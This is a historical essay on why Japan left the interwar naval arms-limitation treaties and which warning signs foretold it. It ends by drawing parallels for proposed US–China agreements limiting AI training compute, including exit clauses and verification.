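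Sadao Asada wrote in both Japanese and English. His 1962 Yale dissertation circulated on microfilm and, according to May, found more readers than many published books. Asada then used naval records that no one had used before to reconstruct the manoeuvres between the Navy Ministry and the Naval General Staff in the 1920s. Schencking, reviewing Asada's *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor* (2006), praises him for bold arguments backed by careful research.

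Asada's boldest claim, as Ota summarises it, is that Kato Tomosaburo's followers were always a minority and that Kato Kanji's faction represented the mainstream of the navy. If so, the purge of 1933–34 removed a small group that had controlled policy against most officers' wishes, and Japan would probably have tried to leave sooner or later even without it. The evidence is mixed. The navy's committee report of 1928 found that the Washington system had benefited Japan, which counts against his claim, though officers could believe this and still want a better ratio.

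*Kaigun* (1997), by David Evans and Mark Peattie, explains the navy through its plans, tactics and ships. It relies heavily on Japanese technical literature and the official war histories. These sources make it strong on why the 70 percent ratio mattered to planners, but former officers wrote much of this material and were likely to present the navy's demands as professional judgements. Ian Gow's *Military Intervention in Pre-War Japanese Politics* (2004), a study of Kato Kanji, treats him as a capable officer defending the General Staff's authority, whereas earlier writers had seen him mainly as a hothead. Gow could also use a printed edition of Kato's diary, published in 1994, which Crowley and Pelz did not have. The diary shows how Kato understood his own conduct, so it is useful but needs to be read with care.

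### Political scientists and the Cold War

American interest in the naval treaties rose and fell with nuclear diplomacy. May recalls that early in the Cold War, sceptics cited the treaties to demand strict enforcement of any agreement on nuclear weapons. Later, as the United States and the Soviet Union prepared to limit missiles, the Oxford scholar Hedley Bull noted that limits on battleships had encouraged work on carriers and submarines. The historians of the 1970s, including Roger Dingman, emphasised domestic politics. Dingman later criticised the leaders' lack of commitment in 1935. Political scientists used the historians' work to warn against treaties without lasting public support, and against assuming that public opinion constrained the Soviet government as it would a democratic one.

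This last warning only partly fits Japan. Public support for the treaties was strong in 1930 but collapsed within a few years, and a theory contrasting democracies with dictatorships does not explain this change well.

Emily Goldman is more favourable to the original bargain in *Sunken Treaties* (1994), arguing that the 1922 treaty worked because it was part of a wider political settlement in the Pacific, whereas later conferences bargained mainly over ships. This helps explain why Hull's refusal to discuss Japan's place in Asia mattered in 1934. But Goldman relied largely on English-language sources, which are better evidence of how the powers defined the settlement than of how Japanese officers came to reject it.

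Scholars also disagree about when that settlement ended. In *After Imperialism*, the historian Akira Iriye popularised the term "Washington system" and dated its collapse to the mid-1920s, at the Peking conference on China's tariffs. According to a paper from the Japan Institute of International Affairs (日本国際問題研究所), later research usually puts the end at the Chinese Nationalists' Northern Expedition or the conquest of Manchuria, and Iriye's own general histories extend the system into the 1930s. If the system had ended by 1931, Japan's notice in 1934 only confirmed this, but the ratio and the freeze on Pacific bases were still in force, and both governments spent months arguing over them.

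Inoue Toshikazu (井上寿一) questions another part of this sequence in *国際連盟脱退後の日本外交*, a study of 1933. He finds that after announcing its withdrawal from the League, Japan pursued quite orthodox cooperation with Britain and the United States, including while preparing for that summer's World Economic Conference in London. If so, Japan did not move steadily from leaving the League to leaving the naval treaties, and something more specific to naval policy must have changed.

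More recently, political scientists such as Ward, Mukherjee and Oh have looked for the cause of the exit in Japan's concern with rank. Their theories depend on historians' evidence and translations, so they share the historians' uncertainty about who in Japan made the decision.

### Diaries and the fall of the treaty faction

Japanese historians have done the most to explain the exit. Since the 1980s, several have worked from the private diaries of people close to the navy's leaders, and each diary suggests that a different person was in control.

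| Historian | Main witness | Who steered the hard line |
|---|---|---|
| Tanaka Hiromi, 1985–86 | Ogasawara Naganari, Admiral Togo's confidant | Ogasawara and other retired officers around Togo |
| Ota, 2010 | Iwamura Seiichi, Osumi's senior adjutant | Fushimi increasingly, with the Ministry's officials |
| Watanabe, 2019 | Hori, supported by Harada and Kato Kanji | Suetsugu, and Kato in Hori's dismissal |

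According to Ota, Tanaka describes Osumi as close to a robot and Fushimi as Ogasawara's complete puppet. Watanabe thinks Kato himself had become Suetsugu's puppet, and cites Harada's surprise that Togo's statements in 1930 matched Suetsugu's almost word for word. Both accounts hold that Togo, in his eighties, was repeating other people's opinions, but they disagree about whose because they rely on different sources. Ogasawara's diary records the meetings he attended, which makes him look important, while Hori had fought Suetsugu for years and saw his influence everywhere.

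Iwamura's diary is a useful source for Ota here because Iwamura worked in the minister's office and had contact with both sides. But he was a Ministry man who disliked the purge, so his diary is strong evidence of what Osumi's staff knew and weaker evidence of what Fushimi wanted.

Ota also calls the hard-liners the "Kato–Suetsugu group" instead of using their usual name, because apart from those two, few members had served much in the Ministry or the General Staff, and he doubts that they had much influence on policy. By his count, only one senior officer in the General Staff after 1933, Kato Takayoshi, was close to them. Ota thinks that once both groups had lost their leaders, officials with no clear policy of their own ran the navy and concentrated on protecting its budget.

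Other Japanese scholars question when the split began. Koike Seiichi (小池聖一), in *ワシントン海軍軍縮会議前後の海軍部内状況*, reconsiders the standard story that it started with the two Katos in Washington. Kato Tomosaburo reversed the navy's policy from expansion to limitation there, yet the navy's reaction was very different from the uproar of 1930. Ota thinks the new defence policy of 1923 kept the disagreement from coming into the open. Kurono Taeru's study of that policy, which Ota cites, makes Kato Tomosaburo look less like a peacemaker. Kurono thinks he wanted to postpone war with the United States and prepare for a long one, whereas Kato Kanji expected a short war that Japan could not avoid.

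The treaty's supporters may also have contributed to their own defeat. Watanabe cites Hiramatsu Ryota's 2013 argument that they mishandled the 1932 fighting in Shanghai while they controlled the navy, and lost authority as a result. On this view, the attacks on Hori were more than a pretext. Watanabe accepts this as part of the explanation.

Some of the hostility may have come from regional ties more than from disagreements about ships. Watanabe's *日本海軍における出身地と人間関係* examines how officers' home provinces shaped their alliances. The captain who stirred up the press against Banno, for example, told reporters that Banno had spoken as he did because he came from Okayama, General Ugaki's home province.

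### Where the two literatures differ

Japanese and English-language historians agree on most of what happened inside the navy. Both treat the 1930 dispute as a turning point, and both think the General Staff's new powers and the retirement of the treaty's supporters weakened resistance to leaving. They disagree about whether the fleet faction took control of the navy. Asada's work has encouraged English-language writers to say it did, but Ota disputes this. If Ota is right, the demand for parity had support well beyond Kato's friends, since it survived their fall from favour.

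Japanese and Western historians also concentrate on different years and evidence. English-language historians know the London talks of 1934–36 well and can follow Matsudaira's conversations with Simon almost week by week, but they have paid less attention to the promotion boards that decided which officers would be available to advise Osumi. Recent Japanese studies cover those boards in detail but include little on American shipbuilding or British offers. Ota observed in a 2004 research report that few earlier studies had dealt with the conferences of the 1930s, including the second one in London. Historians need both kinds of evidence to explain how Osumi, Fushimi, Hirota and Okada settled on parity between July and September 1934.

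## Which signs between 1930 and 1934 would have predicted the breakdown

Historians can read diaries and promotion records that nobody outside Japan's government saw in 1934. A foreign diplomat in Tokyo had to work from speeches, newspapers, lists of retiring officers and what his Japanese acquaintances chose to tell him. To forecast the breakdown, he needed leading indicators, which are signs that appear before a breakdown and give observers reason to think it more likely.

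Japan demanded parity, gave notice on 29 December 1934 and walked out of the London conference in January 1936. Observers forecast the demand and the notice fairly well, but most did not foresee that no new agreement would follow.

### Eight candidate signs

The table lists the signs by how early they appeared, counting back from the notice.

| Sign | Date | Months before the notice | Could outsiders see it? | Explanation it supports |
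|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed expiry date | 6 February 1922, when the powers signed Article XXIII | 155 | Yes | None, but it set the timing |
| Violence against the treaty's defenders | 14 November 1930, the shooting of Hamaguchi | 49 | Yes | Domestic |
| Loss of office by the treaty's defenders | March 1933 to March 1934, the first four retirements | 21 to 9 | The retirements, but not the reasons | Domestic |
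| Departure from a related institution | March 1933, notice to the League | 21 | Yes | Expansion or status |
| Official statements rejecting the ratio | May 1933 and January 1934 | 20 and 11 | Yes | Status or security |
| A partner's rearmament | June 1933 and March 1934 | 18 and 9 | Yes | Security dilemma |
| Transfer of authority to opponents | 1 October 1933, new rules for the General Staff | 15 | Barely | Domestic |
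| Design work on forbidden ships | April 1934, the 18.1-inch gun | 8 | No | Expansion, or a precaution |

Six of the eight signs first appeared between March 1933 and April 1934. The shooting of Hamaguchi came too early to suggest when Japan might leave. Everyone knew from the expiry date when Japan would have to decide, but not what it would choose.

### What observers forecast

The earliest clear warning came in early May 1933, when a Foreign Ministry spokesman said Japan would demand parity in principle at the 1935 conference, according to a cable in Papers Past. He noted that Germany was demanding equality even though it had lost the war. He added that Japan would negotiate practical modifications once Britain and the United States conceded the principle. Matsudaira took much the same position in London eighteen months later.

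The spokesman made his statement six weeks before Roosevelt announced the first American building programme. This weakens the case that American ships prompted Japan's claim to parity, although they may have hardened that claim.

Few people abroad seem to have taken the spokesman at his word. In late September the Hokitika Guardian's *Powers' Navies* (1933) carried a London report that a building race might eventually lead Japan to demand parity. Britain did not plan to intervene, because Japan and the United States were both entitled to build up to their treaty limits.

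Some Americans were quicker to expect Japan to leave. On 19 August 1933 War Minister Araki told the Associated Press that international agreements had never helped Japan when it needed help. According to the United Press Association's *Frank Interview*, people in New York took this to mean that Japan would denounce both naval treaties. They were essentially right, sixteen months in advance, but their evidence was thin because Araki ran the army, not the navy, and he resigned five months later.

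Navy Minister Osumi gave a first, milder warning in September 1933, when he told an American news agency that Japan would demand new ratios at the next conference. Japan had demanded better ratios in 1921 and 1930 and then settled for less, so an experienced reader had little reason to expect Japan to leave the treaties. The Manawatu Standard's *Rumours Denied* (1933) went further that month, reporting that the American building programme had led Japan to set up a naval commission to prepare a claim to parity, which the Japanese regarded as incontestable.

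On 27 January 1934 Osumi told the Diet that Japan would notify the other powers within twelve months that the ratios had to change, and that Japan needed parity to defend itself, according to the Taranaki Daily News' *Japan's Naval Ambition* (1934). Japan met that deadline with four weeks to spare. Osumi could also have meant that Japan would ask to revise the treaty, which Article XXI allowed, and Grew reported that Hirota told the Diet four days later that Japan had not yet decided its policy. But a forecaster who took Osumi literally would have predicted Japan's action correctly.

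The evidence grew over the next six months. In May, Osumi called for Japan to free itself from the treaties. In mid-July, the United Press Association's *Naval Policy* reported that naval leaders, including Prince Fushimi and Admiral Suetsugu, had approved his policy for presentation to the cabinet. The policy's first point was to abolish the ratios, and its last was to have the British and American fleets shrink towards Japan's strength.

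The American naval attaché in Tokyo, Fred Rogers, made the most precise forecast. According to the World War II Multimedia Database, he wrote on 7 September 1934 that Japan would demand equality and would denounce the Washington treaty before the end of the year to clear the way for a new treaty based on parity. Both predictions came true before the year ended. But the Japanese government had decided by early September, so Rogers may have been passing on a decision he had heard about.

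### Reassurances that proved wrong

Private assurances misled the Americans more than public speeches did. That same September, Yoshida Shigeru brought Grew a confidential message from Hirota, who hoped Grew would not be misled by the uncompromising tone of the Japanese press. Hirota said Japan's position at the conference would not necessarily be so rigid. Yoshida added that Saionji had chosen Okada as prime minister to make the conference a success and that Osumi's views were close to Okada's, but he also warned Grew against too much optimism.

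Later that month Hirota told the American chargé that the Washington treaty "should be allowed to expire in 1936", according to the U.S. State Department. The treaty could end only if a power gave notice, so Hirota was announcing Japan's exit while making it sound as if the treaty would lapse by itself. He also hoped for a new understanding that would eventually reduce every navy to the strength it needed to protect its own coast.

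The navy's personnel changes were also a mixed signal. In July 1934 a moderate admiral became prime minister, and in November the hard-liner Suetsugu lost his fleet command. Anyone who tracked only the hard-liners' careers would have thought an exit less likely just as it approached.

At the end of the London talks, Yamamoto and Admiral Chatfield showed Standley their tentative building schedule for 1937 to 1942. It gave Japan far fewer heavy ships than Britain, though more destroyers and submarines:

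| New ships, 1937–42 | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 6 | 2 |
| Aircraft carriers | 2 | 0 |
| Heavy cruisers | 0 | 0 |
| Light cruisers | 131,000 tons | 60,000 tons |
| Destroyers | 37,500 tons | 60,000 tons |
| Submarines | 17,500 tons | 60,000 tons |

Japan's half of the schedule was a poor guide to what the Japanese government would accept, because Matsudaira and Yamamoto refused to take responsibility for it. But an American who saw the figures could reasonably have concluded that Japan wanted only the appearance of equality.

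Grew expected a compromise. In a despatch of 27 December 1934, two days before the notice, Grew (1934) wrote that Japan would "under no circumstances" invite a naval race. He admitted that this was guesswork, but he pointed to Japan's finances. The army and navy were taking about 47 percent of a budget of 2.19 billion yen, and he expected the national debt to reach 9.9 billion in 1936, nearly as much as the national income of 1930. He thought Japan's leaders could reshape public opinion through propaganda once they saw that parity was impossible.

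The embassy's naval attaché, whose office had correctly forecast the notice in September, fully agreed with the despatch and so endorsed a poor forecast in December. In fairness to Grew, he expected Japan to compromise only after the United States had finished building to its treaty limits, and the conference failed before that happened. But he also expected new Japanese proposals in the meantime, and in London Japan mostly repeated its old one.

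Six months later Grew recommended building up the American navy, partly to help a group of Japanese admirals he considered reasonable. According to the U.S. State Department, he thought they could then show younger officers that Japan had no hope of parity. The group included Nomura, Kobayashi and Nagano, but Nagano led the delegation that walked out of the London naval conference in January 1936.

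### Signs that had appeared before Japan signed

Any sign that was also present before the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 is weak evidence that Japan would leave, because Japan signed both treaties and the sign would have been a false alarm.

Political murder would not have predicted the breakdown. On 4 November 1921, eight days before the Washington conference opened, a railway worker stabbed Prime Minister Hara Takashi to death at Tokyo Station. Japan still attended the conference and signed. The attack on Prime Minister Hamaguchi at the same station came after the 1930 treaty, and Japan then kept to the treaty for the four years before it gave notice.

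American rearmament is an even worse predictor. The United States was carrying out the largest naval programme in its history when Japan came to Washington in 1921. In February 1929, fourteen months before the London signing, Congress authorised fifteen heavy cruisers. Kato Tomosaburo and Hamaguchi both saw the danger of a building race with the United States as a reason to accept limits, but in 1934 Osumi cited foreign armament as a reason to escape them. The effect of a rival's shipbuilding on the treaties therefore depended on who was making policy in Tokyo.

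Japan had also considered illegal ships before. Hiraga sketched a 62,000-ton battleship in September 1929, seven months before Japan signed the London treaty. One architect's sketch was a much smaller commitment than the gun project that began in April 1934, but an outsider who learned of either would have struggled to tell how serious it was. Foreign intelligence learned little about the real designs, so forecasters could not have used this sign anyway.

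Official statements need more careful reading, because Japan complained before every conference. *Japan and Naval Parity* (Auckland Star, 1934) noted that Japan had demanded 10-10-7 at Washington and accepted less. Before the 1922 and 1930 treaties, Japan was asking for a larger share under a ratio, but in 1933 and 1934 its officials rejected the idea of a smaller share altogether, and there was no history of such statements ending in compromise.

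Resentment of low rank was an unreliable sign for the same reason. As Oh argues, Japan accepted naval limits after the insults of 1919 and 1924. France also ranked low, with a capital-ship allowance a third of the American one, and was quarrelling with Italy over whether their fleets should be equal. Yet both countries refused to join Japan in ending the treaty.

Two signs pass the test: the treaty's defenders lost office, and authority moved to its opponents. In 1922 the navy minister led the delegation and favoured limitation. In 1930 treaty supporters held the main posts in the Ministry, and the cabinet overruled the General Staff. Japan signed in April 1930 even though Kato Kanji, an opponent, was chief of the General Staff, so an opponent in a senior post was not enough to stop it. Japan left only after the General Staff had gained the right to draft the navy's force requirements.

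### The Geneva conference of 1927

President Coolidge called the Geneva conference to extend the Washington ratio to cruisers and smaller ships. France and Italy declined to come, so only the United States, Britain and Japan took part. The talks ran from 20 June to 4 August 1927 and ended without a treaty.

The Americans proposed 300,000 tons of cruisers each for themselves and Britain, and 180,000 for Japan. Japan wanted a ratio higher than 60 percent, and 70 percent would have given it 210,000 tons, about 30,000 more than the Americans proposed. Britain wanted 70 cruisers totaling about 560,000 tons to protect its trade routes, about 260,000 more than the Americans proposed.

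A forecaster watching Japan for the eight signs would have missed this failure, because a quarrel between Britain and the United States caused it. The signs can help detect that one member is preparing to leave, but they are little help in judging whether the others can agree.

Geneva also shows that a conference can fail without causing a breakdown. No country gave notice of withdrawal after the talks collapsed, the Washington limits on battleships and carriers stayed in force, and the same three countries agreed on cruiser limits in London less than three years later. By January 1936, however, the existing treaties were due to end within a year, so failure in London meant that no limits on total tonnage would remain. An expiry date makes a disagreement much more damaging, though it does not make one more likely.

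### The Anglo-German Naval Agreement

On 18 June 1935 Germany agreed to limit its navy permanently to 35 percent of British tonnage. Hitler renounced the agreement on 28 April 1939. The German case is a useful check on the Japanese signs because the two countries had much in common in the early 1930s but behaved differently for a time.

Germany walked out of the League and the World Disarmament Conference in October 1933, and in March 1935 it rejected the Treaty of Versailles's limits on its army and air force. Yet it signed a naval limit twenty months after the walkout, whereas Japan ended one twenty-one months after giving notice that it would leave the League. Germany's contempt for related agreements therefore did not stop it from signing a new one, though that contempt was a better guide to whether Germany would keep it.

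British ministers knew about this record when they signed. In January 1935 Simon told King George V that the practical choice was between a Germany that rearmed without any agreement and one that accepted some regulation. An agreement can be worthwhile despite a high risk that a partner will leave, if it limits the partner in the meantime or delays a race.

The signs that predicted Japan's withdrawal would not have predicted Germany's renunciation of the Anglo-German Naval Agreement. Joachim von Ribbentrop, the agreement's negotiator and main German sponsor, had been promoted to foreign minister by the time Hitler renounced it. The German navy also had no need to win authority from a ministry. Its commander, Admiral Erich Raeder, had thought the 35 percent limit too low, but Hitler overruled him in 1935 and later changed his own mind. Personnel changes are informative only where several groups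 compete to make policy.

The agreement also had no expiry date, and its limit had barely begun to constrain Germany. The British Admiralty had estimated that Germany could not reach 35 percent before 1942. The best warning was probably Plan Z, a large building programme that Hitler approved in January 1939, three months before the renunciation, but it was secret, like the Yamato designs.

### Ranking the signs

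The ranking below orders signs by reliability, then by lead time when their records are similar. The expiry date is unranked because it indicates only when a decision will come.

| Rank | Sign | Longest lead (months) | Present before 1922 signing? | Present before 1930 signing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of office by the treaty's defenders | 21 | No | No |
| 2 | Transfer of authority to opponents | 15 | No | No |
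| 3 | Official rejection of any lower ratio | 20 | Only demands for 70 percent | Only demands for 70 percent |
| 4 | Departure from a related institution | 21 | No | No |
| 5 | Violence against defenders | 49 | Yes | No |
| 6 | A partner's rearmament | 18 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | Design work on forbidden ships | 8 | No treaty yet | Yes |

Japan's departure from the League was a weaker sign than the official statements because Germany signed a naval agreement after leaving the League. Violence was a stronger sign than rearmament because it was missing before Japan signed the 1930 treaty, but it was not useful for predicting when Japan would leave the naval treaties.

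Someone who could read only newspapers should have given the most weight to official statements. Newspapers reported the retirements, but few foreigners could have known that Yamanashi or Sakonji had gone because of their part in the 1930 treaty. Even comments by Japanese public figures were hard to interpret. In November 1934, after an American newspaper quoted the former prime minister Saito Makoto as saying that Japan was divided over its navy, a Japanese embassy denied it and said the country was united.

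The strongest warning was that Japan publicly demanded equality while people who would not accept less controlled its naval policy. Japan had also made public demands in 1921 and 1930, but the ministers in charge then were willing to compromise. By October 1933, fifteen months before Japan gave notice, an insider could see that this had changed. Outsiders could see it in January 1934, when Osumi, the navy minister, made the demand himself in a speech to the Diet.

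### How far a few cases can go

No single sign could have helped a forecaster much, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that at the start of 1933 he thought Japan was equally likely to stay or leave. He could update his odds of an exit by multiplying them by how many times more often a sign appears before an exit than before a signing. With only one exit and two signings to count, the raw ratio would be meaningless. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by adding two imaginary cases, one with the sign and one without, to both the exits and the signings.

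Each sign in the ranking was present before the single exit, so its estimated frequency before an exit is 2 in 3. A sign that was present before k of the two signings has an estimated frequency before a signing of (k + 1) in 4.

| Signings the sign preceded | Ratio | Chance of exit, starting from 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 73 percent |
| One | 1.3 | 57 percent |
| Both | 0.9 | 47 percent |

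The retirements alone would therefore have raised the forecaster's estimate of a breakdown from 50 to 73 percent. American rearmament, which preceded both signings, should have left his estimate near 50 percent.

The retirements, the new rules for the General Staff, the official statements and the League exit all had clean records in Japan. Together they would raise the chance of a treaty exit to 98 percent if they were independent, but the first three partly reflect one change inside the navy, because Osumi ordered the retirements, accepted the new rules and made the most important statements. Counting those three as one sign and the League exit as another gives 88 percent. Even that may be too high, because the conquest of Manchuria led to the League exit and also strengthened the officers who wanted to leave the treaties.

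Hindsight is a more serious problem than the arithmetic. Anyone listing signs today knows that Japan left, and will tend to pick events that pointed toward the exit and forget those that pointed the other way, such as Okada's appointment or the building schedule Yamamoto discussed. A fairer test would fix the list first and then apply it to many treaties, including those forgotten because they survived.

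Contemporaries also overstated in hindsight how widely the notice had been expected. The day after it was given, the British Official Wireless' *Naval Treaty* quoted The Times calling it "universally foreseen", and Time wrote that all the world had long expected it. Diplomats did expect it by then, since Matsudaira had told Davis two months earlier. But on 12 September, five days after Rogers sent his forecast to Washington, the Otago Daily Times had described Japan's attitude as "one of the most uncertain factors" in the coming conference.

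## What the case suggests about AI agreements

Forecasters can't apply these signs to artificial intelligence until there is an agreement that someone could leave. The United States and China, the two leading developers of AI, have no treaty limiting it. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, but set no limits. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI), it was unclear which incidents would call for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

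### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first exchange that month, during trade negotiations in the United States. The White House said the next would follow by November, and the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*) gave the date as 27 November. On 24 November, Abiri (2026) suggested in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for the Chinese news site Caixin, that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the November meeting took place.

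The results Washington announced came from Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen a week earlier. Bessent had said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the news report *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the summit, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he did not say what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them.

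According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent described a more specific understanding that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Trump and Xi may have meant it, but a later government could drop it without breaking a treaty. Matsudaira's assurance in 1934 that Japan would never build up to a common limit had the same weakness.

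The United States also has a domestic arrangement, a White House accord on AI that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court could enforce it, so a company would not need an exit clause to leave.

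### Two proposals for binding limits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter arrangement. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ceiling is about a quarter of the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations already used to train DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model. Existing models would stay in use, whereas the 1922 treaty required countries to scrap existing battleships.

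To enforce the ceiling, governments would locate the specialised chips used to train AI and track new ones as they were made. Any set of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The agreement would also ban some research, because better training methods produce more capable AI with the same computing power. A council of the United States and China would govern it at first. It would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist, and suggest reaching it in stages.

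Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a five-year term for a similar ceiling on computing, signed by China and NATO members. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the ceiling, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could withdraw earlier on four months' notice if it cited extraordinary events.

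### What the exit clauses give a party that wants to leave

Japan gave notice to terminate the Washington treaty less than 13 years after signing it, and under Article XXIII the treaty ended two years after the notice. Finke's appendix wrongly places the notice at the end of a 24-year period.

| | Washington treaty, 1922 | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest exit | 31 December 1936, almost 15 years after signing | Four months after a party cites extraordinary events |
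| Notice | Two years | Four months |
| Reason needed | None | Extraordinary events |
| Effect on the others | The treaty ends for all | The others remain bound |
| If the parties do nothing at the end of the term | The treaty continues | The agreement ends |

Finke chose a four-month notice period so that signatories could get free of the ceiling in time to stay ahead of a country outside the agreement. He imagines that this country has bought enough chips to match the leaders and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, and the shortest planned time for one using a gigawatt of power is twelve months. By his count, 28 percent of a sample of 86 international agreements have notice periods of four months or less.

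But a signatory that had simply decided to race could use the same clause. A ceiling on training would not stop it from building a data centre, so it could start one on the day it gave notice and perhaps have it ready when the ceiling lifted. In the 1930s the other powers had much more time to respond. American yards needed at least three years to build an aircraft carrier, so a navy that laid down an extra carrier when the treaty ended would not have had it before 1940, five years after Japan's notice.

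The two-year notice period also left time to negotiate. Article XXIII required a conference within a year of any notice, and in March 1936 three of the powers signed a new treaty, nine months before the old one ended. If the old treaty had required only four months' notice, its limits would have lapsed in April 1935, before the London conference opened. The extra time let the three signatories agree on ship sizes and gun calibres before anyone could legally exceed the old limits, though it did not bring Japan back.

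A long notice period has a drawback, which Finke takes seriously. Governments will probably revise their views of AI faster than their views of most other subjects, and a government that cannot leave an agreement may cheat. Japan had a lawful way out and gave its notice openly, but it might have hidden more than a battleship design if it had been bound for another ten years.

The requirement to give a reason for leaving would probably not have kept Japan in the treaties. Japan could have cited the American building programmes, although these stayed within the treaty limits. Finke's own survey includes two similar cases. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing possible missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, citing American hostility, and many other members still do not recognise its withdrawal.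 Having to defend a reason might have helped officials such as Hirota, who worried about being blamed for the rupture, but he also wanted to end the treaties.

The last row of the table may matter most. To end the Washington treaty, Japan had to give written notice on its own, two years ahead. Under Finke's proposal, a party that wanted out in the fifth year could reject every set of conditions, decline an extension and wait for the agreement to expire. The 1930 treaty's cruiser limits ended this way, without any country giving notice. A party that had decided to leave would look like any other government in a difficult negotiation, and the others might learn its intentions only when the agreement ended.

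A five-year term would also have brought the first renewal forward. Counted from its signing in February 1922, the Washington treaty would have expired in February 1927, four months before the Geneva conference, where Britain and the United States failed to agree on cruisers. The longer term kept the battleship limits in force during that dispute. But the treaty's supporters still ran Japan's navy ministry in 1927, so Japan would probably have renewed it. Shorter terms mean more frequent renewals, and whether that helps an agreement depends on whether the governments in power support it.

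Finke adds that if no outside country could develop leading AI, he would not recommend a withdrawal clause at all, partly because the Washington treaty was relatively successful. The treaty's record supports this only for the years when no party could leave, since Japan ended it on the first date that Article XXIII allowed.

Scher and colleagues would make leaving harder in a different way. Most of a country's chips would sit in monitored buildings, so a government that wanted to use them freely would have to remove or evade the inspectors. The other members could then impose sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt the work by other means. But the chips would still exist, and Scher and colleagues concede that a country could move quickly once it decided to defy the agreement. If all the chips and their factories were destroyed instead, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They chose to keep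 the chips so that people could go on using existing AI.

An AI treaty could also have no withdrawal clause. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a party generally cannot withdraw from such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Under a naval treaty like this, Japan would have had to choose between staying and breaking the law. That might have strengthened the treaty's supporters in Tokyo, or it might have kept Japan from signing in 1922.

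### Signs to watch in an AI agreement

The signs that preceded Japan's exit have rough equivalents in an AI agreement between the United States and China:

| Sign | What it might look like | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement's defenders lose office | The officials who negotiated the limits leave or move to lesser posts | The public would see the moves, but mainly insiders would know the reasons |
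| Authority moves to its opponents | A military or industrial agency gains the right to set the ceiling or judge compliance | Officials, and foreign negotiators who notice who now sits opposite them |
| A demand for parity | One side rejects any limit that leaves it behind | Anyone |
| Work on forbidden systems | New data centres, stockpiled chips, research on banned methods | Inspectors, chip makers and intelligence agencies for the first two; mainly employees for the third |
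| An approaching expiry date | The fifth year of a five-year term | Anyone who has read the agreement |

Personnel changes would be harder to interpret in Washington than they were in Tokyo. The retirement of several Navy Ministry men in a row was unusual, but a new American president replaces most senior officials at once, for reasons that may have nothing to do with AI. Any five-year agreement would span at least one presidential election. In the autumn of 2026 Trump replaced the White House cyber director after a series of technology outages, and an observer could learn little from that without knowing what the old and new directors thought about limits.

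An official's reputation as a hawk or dove may not help either. KJZZ reports that Bessent takes a harder line on China than Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who favours selling it American chips. Yet Bessent leads the AI dialogue, so it would be hard to tell from his reputation whether his departure made an agreement more or less likely to last. In Japan the useful division was between officers who accepted limits and officers who did not, and some of the first group also distrusted the United States.

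Authority over AI policy is already divided. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the dialogue is part of the two countries' trade consultations. The US Commerce Department controls chip exports, and on 16 November it tightened the rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The two countries' armed forces have their own contacts. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), defence officials held talks on crisis communications in Washington in early November and on unsafe encounters at sea in Shanghai two weeks later. They were also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but disagreement within the American government had slowed it.

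The understanding about human control would be a good place to watch for a transfer of authority. The Treasury Secretary announced it, but the two militaries would have to carry it out. Somebody must decide what counts as a major operation and how much a person has to do to be "involved". If the armed forces wrote those definitions alone, they would gain a power like the one Japan's General Staff won in October 1933, when it gained the right to draft the navy's force requirements. That would not prove that they meant to abandon the understanding, since they could be writing the definitions because they know best how their weapons work.

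Both sides already use the language of parity. In September a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said the dialogue should serve a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's senior policy official, said the United States insisted on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific. These phrases are too common to predict much. In Japan's case the warning was its rejection of any smaller share on principle, not its earlier requests for a better ratio. A Chinese request for more American chips would resemble Japan's earlier requests, while a declaration that China would accept no ceiling as long as the United States restricted chip exports would be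 closer to Osumi's speech of January 1934.

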